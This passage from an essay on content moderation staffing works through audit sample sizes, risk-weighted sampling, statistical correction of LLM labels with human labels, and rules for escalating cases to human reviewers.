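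A clean result for the whole service also reveals little about its smaller languages. Drug-safety specialists face the same problem with patients of different ages, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. Each subgroup needs its own sample. A separate limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of 20 languages requires reviewing 600,000 items, which takes 10,000 hours, or about 79 reviewers for a month. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for each language would require eight reviewers for a month.

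Clean audits in 20 languages also give less confidence about all the languages together than each audit gives about its own language. If the true rate in every language were exactly at the limit, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one audit found nothing. To be 95 percent confident about all 20 languages at once, the service would have to check about twice as many items.

Large platforms can afford monthly audits at 1 in 10,000 in all 24 official EU languages. These would take about 95 reviewers, or 2.5 percent of the number TikTok reported for the EU in August 2026. It would be difficult to find enough reviewers who read Maltese or Irish.

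Auditors are unlikely to find zero violations unless the system's true violation rate is far below the limit. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, a sample of 30,000 items will contain at least one violation 78 percent of the time, and finding one raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. Auditors can also overlook violations, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a report of no harm. If auditors overlook 30 percent of violations, a clean audit of 30,000 items rules out only rates above 1 in 7,000.

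Audits of unflagged items don't supply many new examples of violations to learn from either, because few of those items contain any. Suppose the service also selects 500 recent, difficult items a week in each of its 20 languages and has three people label each item. At one minute per label, that takes 500 hours a week, or about 17 reviewers.

### Sampling the risky items more often

A service can estimate prevalence with more certainty from the same hours of auditing if, like Pinterest, it oversamples risky items. Suppose a classifier rates 1 million of 100 million views as risky. Reviewers check 5,000 random views from the risky group and find 500 violations. They check another 5,000 from the remaining 99 million and find one. Scaled up to the full groups, these results imply 100,000 violations among the risky views and 19,800 among the others, so prevalence is about 0.12 percent. A plain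 random sample of 10,000 would have contained about 12 violations and given a considerably less certain estimate.

This correction works even when the classifier is poor, as long as every item has some known chance of being sampled. But in the example, one post represents 19,800 estimated violations, so the estimate would have changed a great deal if the reviewers had happened to find none or three. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from views the classifier labeled safe.

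Dobi and colleagues report that in Pinterest's daily measurements, sampling by both views and risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent. Relying much more heavily on the score produced an interval almost three times as wide as the moderate version did, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights in the estimate. Making the simulated scores much less accurate left the estimates correct on average but widened the interval by 63 percent. If the classifier gets worse, reviewers therefore have to label more items to get the same precision.

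Pinterest's LLM labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each type of violation. At one minute each, 100,000 items would occupy about 280 reviewers every day. Dobi and colleagues stress that the items people use to check the LLM must be sampled the same way as the items it labels, since a conveniently chosen test set can misstate how often the LLM errs on what users see. They also found that daily changes in the estimate often come from unclear policies and changing topics, which a larger sample can't fix.

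### Correcting machine labels with human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. Suppose an LLM marks 0.22 percent of a million random items as violations. Reviewers label another 50,000 random items and find violations in 0.12 percent of them, while the LLM marks 0.20 percent of the same 50,000. The LLM's figure is evidently 0.08 percentage points too high, so the service subtracts that from 0.22 and gets 0.14 percent.

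The method doesn't assume anything about the LLM's accuracy. But *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) explains that the human-labeled and machine-labeled samples must come from the same population, and that the LLM must not have learned from the labels used to correct it. Last month's human labels can't safely correct this month's machine labels, because the content may have changed. The human labels must also be correct.

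A poor LLM doesn't bias the result, but it can make the result so uncertain that the service would have done better to ignore the LLM. *PPI++ (2023)* fixes this by giving the machine labels a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (machine average on the large sample) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on the small sample.

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation? (2026)* notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ can guarantee an estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

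The number of human labels this saves depends heavily on how rare violations are. For a given precision, the number of human labels needed is proportional to the variance of (human label − λ × machine label). The table applies this to a service where 0.1 percent of items are violations and machine labels are practically free.

| LLM's recall | Harmless items it wrongly marks | Human labels needed, λ = 1 | Human labels needed, best λ |
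|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 20% | 19% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 300% | 75% |

The percentages compare each case with using human labels alone. The original form of the method saves no human work if the LLM wrongly marks even one harmless item in 1,000. The LLM in the top row misses a tenth of the violations but still saves four-fifths of the human work because it raises so few false alarms.

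*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation (2026)* cites a more general result that corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed when an LLM judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates. A company that checks its newest model with one of similar quality should therefore expect to save at most half the labeling work. The saving can be larger if the judge is better than the system it checks, as when the company has a stronger model that is too expensive to run on all traffic.

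Other methods use human labels similarly. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks (2020)* uses a small labelled set to estimate the probability that an item with a given classifier score is a violation, then applies these estimates to all items. *Noisy but Valid (2026)* estimates a judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set and accounts for them when testing whether a model is safe enough.

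None of these methods can correct for a kind of violation that the software and the LLM both miss unless an example happens to be in the sample that people review. If the sample contains none, the rule of three still sets the upper limit on how common that violation could be, based only on the number of human labels.

### Escalating when reviewers are already busy

The formula takes the number of escalated cases as given, but a service decides which cases are worth a reviewer's time. Lykouris and Weng describe this decision as balancing three losses. If nobody reviews a post, the system treats it like others of its type, which causes some harm because individual posts differ (idiosyncratic loss). If the system escalates the post, the post may do harm while it waits for review, and it delays the posts behind it (delay loss). If the system has too few labels to estimate whether a type is usually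 harmful, it may treat every unreviewed post of that type wrongly (classification loss).

One paper compares two extreme policies in a simple case where one post arrives per period and a reviewer takes two periods on average to finish a post. At best, the reviewer could halve the harm. Escalating nothing loses all of that benefit. Escalating everything loses at least a third of it, because the queue grows so long that people have stopped looking at the posts by the time the reviewer reaches them. So sending every case to a person can be a bad policy even if that person never makes a mistake.

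Lykouris and Weng's own rule escalates a post when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

Here r is the expected harm per period if the system doesn't check the post, ℓ is how many more periods people will see it, and Q is how many posts of the same type are already waiting. The rule sets β to 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime of any post. With four types and lifetimes of 100 periods, β is 0.05. The system then sends another post with an expected harm of 1 for review only if no more than five posts of its type are waiting, and one with an expected harm of 0.2 only if no more than one is. If posts lived 100 times as long, the extra loss from either extreme policy could grow a hundredfold, but the guaranteed limit on this rule's extra loss would grow only about tenfold. No fixed rule in a broad class can do fundamentally better.

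The rule works only if the harmfulness of each type is known. In another of their examples, half of all text posts and 95 percent of videos are harmful, but the system has no labels for videos. Reviewers always take the next case from the longest queue. Text posts stay relevant much longer than videos, so more of them are waiting at any time, and reviewers almost certainly never open a video. The system keeps classifying videos as harmless and leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng's small priority queue for uncertain types solves this, but it takes some review time away from more urgent cases.

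*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a similar choice for LLMs that can pass questions to human experts. In its experiments, the LLM answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system can estimate how often the LLM is right at each level of confidence only from questions the experts have finished. The method assumes at first that the LLM is unreliable, and it escalates a question if the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs the burden of review, including the delay for later questions. The longer the queue, the lower the LLM's expected accuracy must be for the method to escalate a question.

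In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Under the paper's formula, the best policy never escalates a question if the LLM is right more than about 69 percent of the time at that confidence level. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 10 instead, the cut-off could rise to about 97 percent. The number of cases a service escalates, and therefore the number of reviewers it needs, depends on how serious it considers a mistake, not just on the model's accuracy.

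The researchers tested the method with small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical questions. On the mathematics problems, confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy, and a system that relied on it did about as well as the learning method. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time, and relying on the stated confidence caused 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning method. A service should therefore test an LLM's confidence against human decisions in each subject before using it to decide what people see.

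Like Lykouris and Weng, Saketos and colleagues assume that people always judge correctly, which is doubtful for insults and satire. Lykouris and Weng also assume a known period of relevance for each post. In Saketos and colleagues' experiments, the questions have definite answers and the LLM's accuracy at each confidence level stays constant. Neither team tested its method on a live moderation queue. The qualitative results seem more reliable than the exact thresholds.

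Either method would make a shortage of reviewers harder to see. The system escalates fewer cases when the queue is long, so even a team that is far too small has a short queue, and its manager could conclude from the number of escalated cases that the team is large enough. To find how many reviewers it needs, the service should record how many cases it would have escalated with an empty queue and put that number into the formula.

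### How much a better classifier saves

We can now add up the hypothetical service's staffing needs, this time counting people who work five-day weeks. We assume that 10 percent of its automatic actions are wrongful, and that users appeal a fifth of these and one in 30 of the justified ones, which gives the 5 percent appeal rate used above. We then suppose the classifier improves, so that it escalates a tenth as many cases and only 1 percent of its automatic actions are wrongful.

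| Work | Staff now | Staff with the better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 97 | 10 |
| Appeals | 109 | 84 |
| Monthly audit in 20 languages | 79 | 79 |
| Fresh labels | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 302 | 190 |

Even with this large improvement, the service still needs almost two-thirds of its staff. Most appeals in this example come from users whose content did break the rules, and they keep appealing however accurate the classifier is. The service could reduce its staff further by letting an LLM decide simple appeals. Another option is to audit every three months, which would cut the audit staff to about 26.

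The 96 auditors and labellers also serve as the reserve. About 69 of them are at work on any given day, just enough to handle the extra cases if the original 10,000 escalated cases doubled. The service may still need this reserve with the better classifier, because a surge may consist of new material that the classifier can't judge. If the service gave all auditing to an LLM, it would lose both its audit and its reserve.

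The size of an audit depends on the rate the service wants to rule out and very little on its traffic. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would need only about two people for escalated cases and appeals, but it would still need 79 auditors. Small services will have to accept looser limits or share auditors.

Auditing can take more work when the classifier improves. To show that misses have fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, reviewers have to check ten times as many items, and the service-wide audit alone takes 40 people instead of four for a month.
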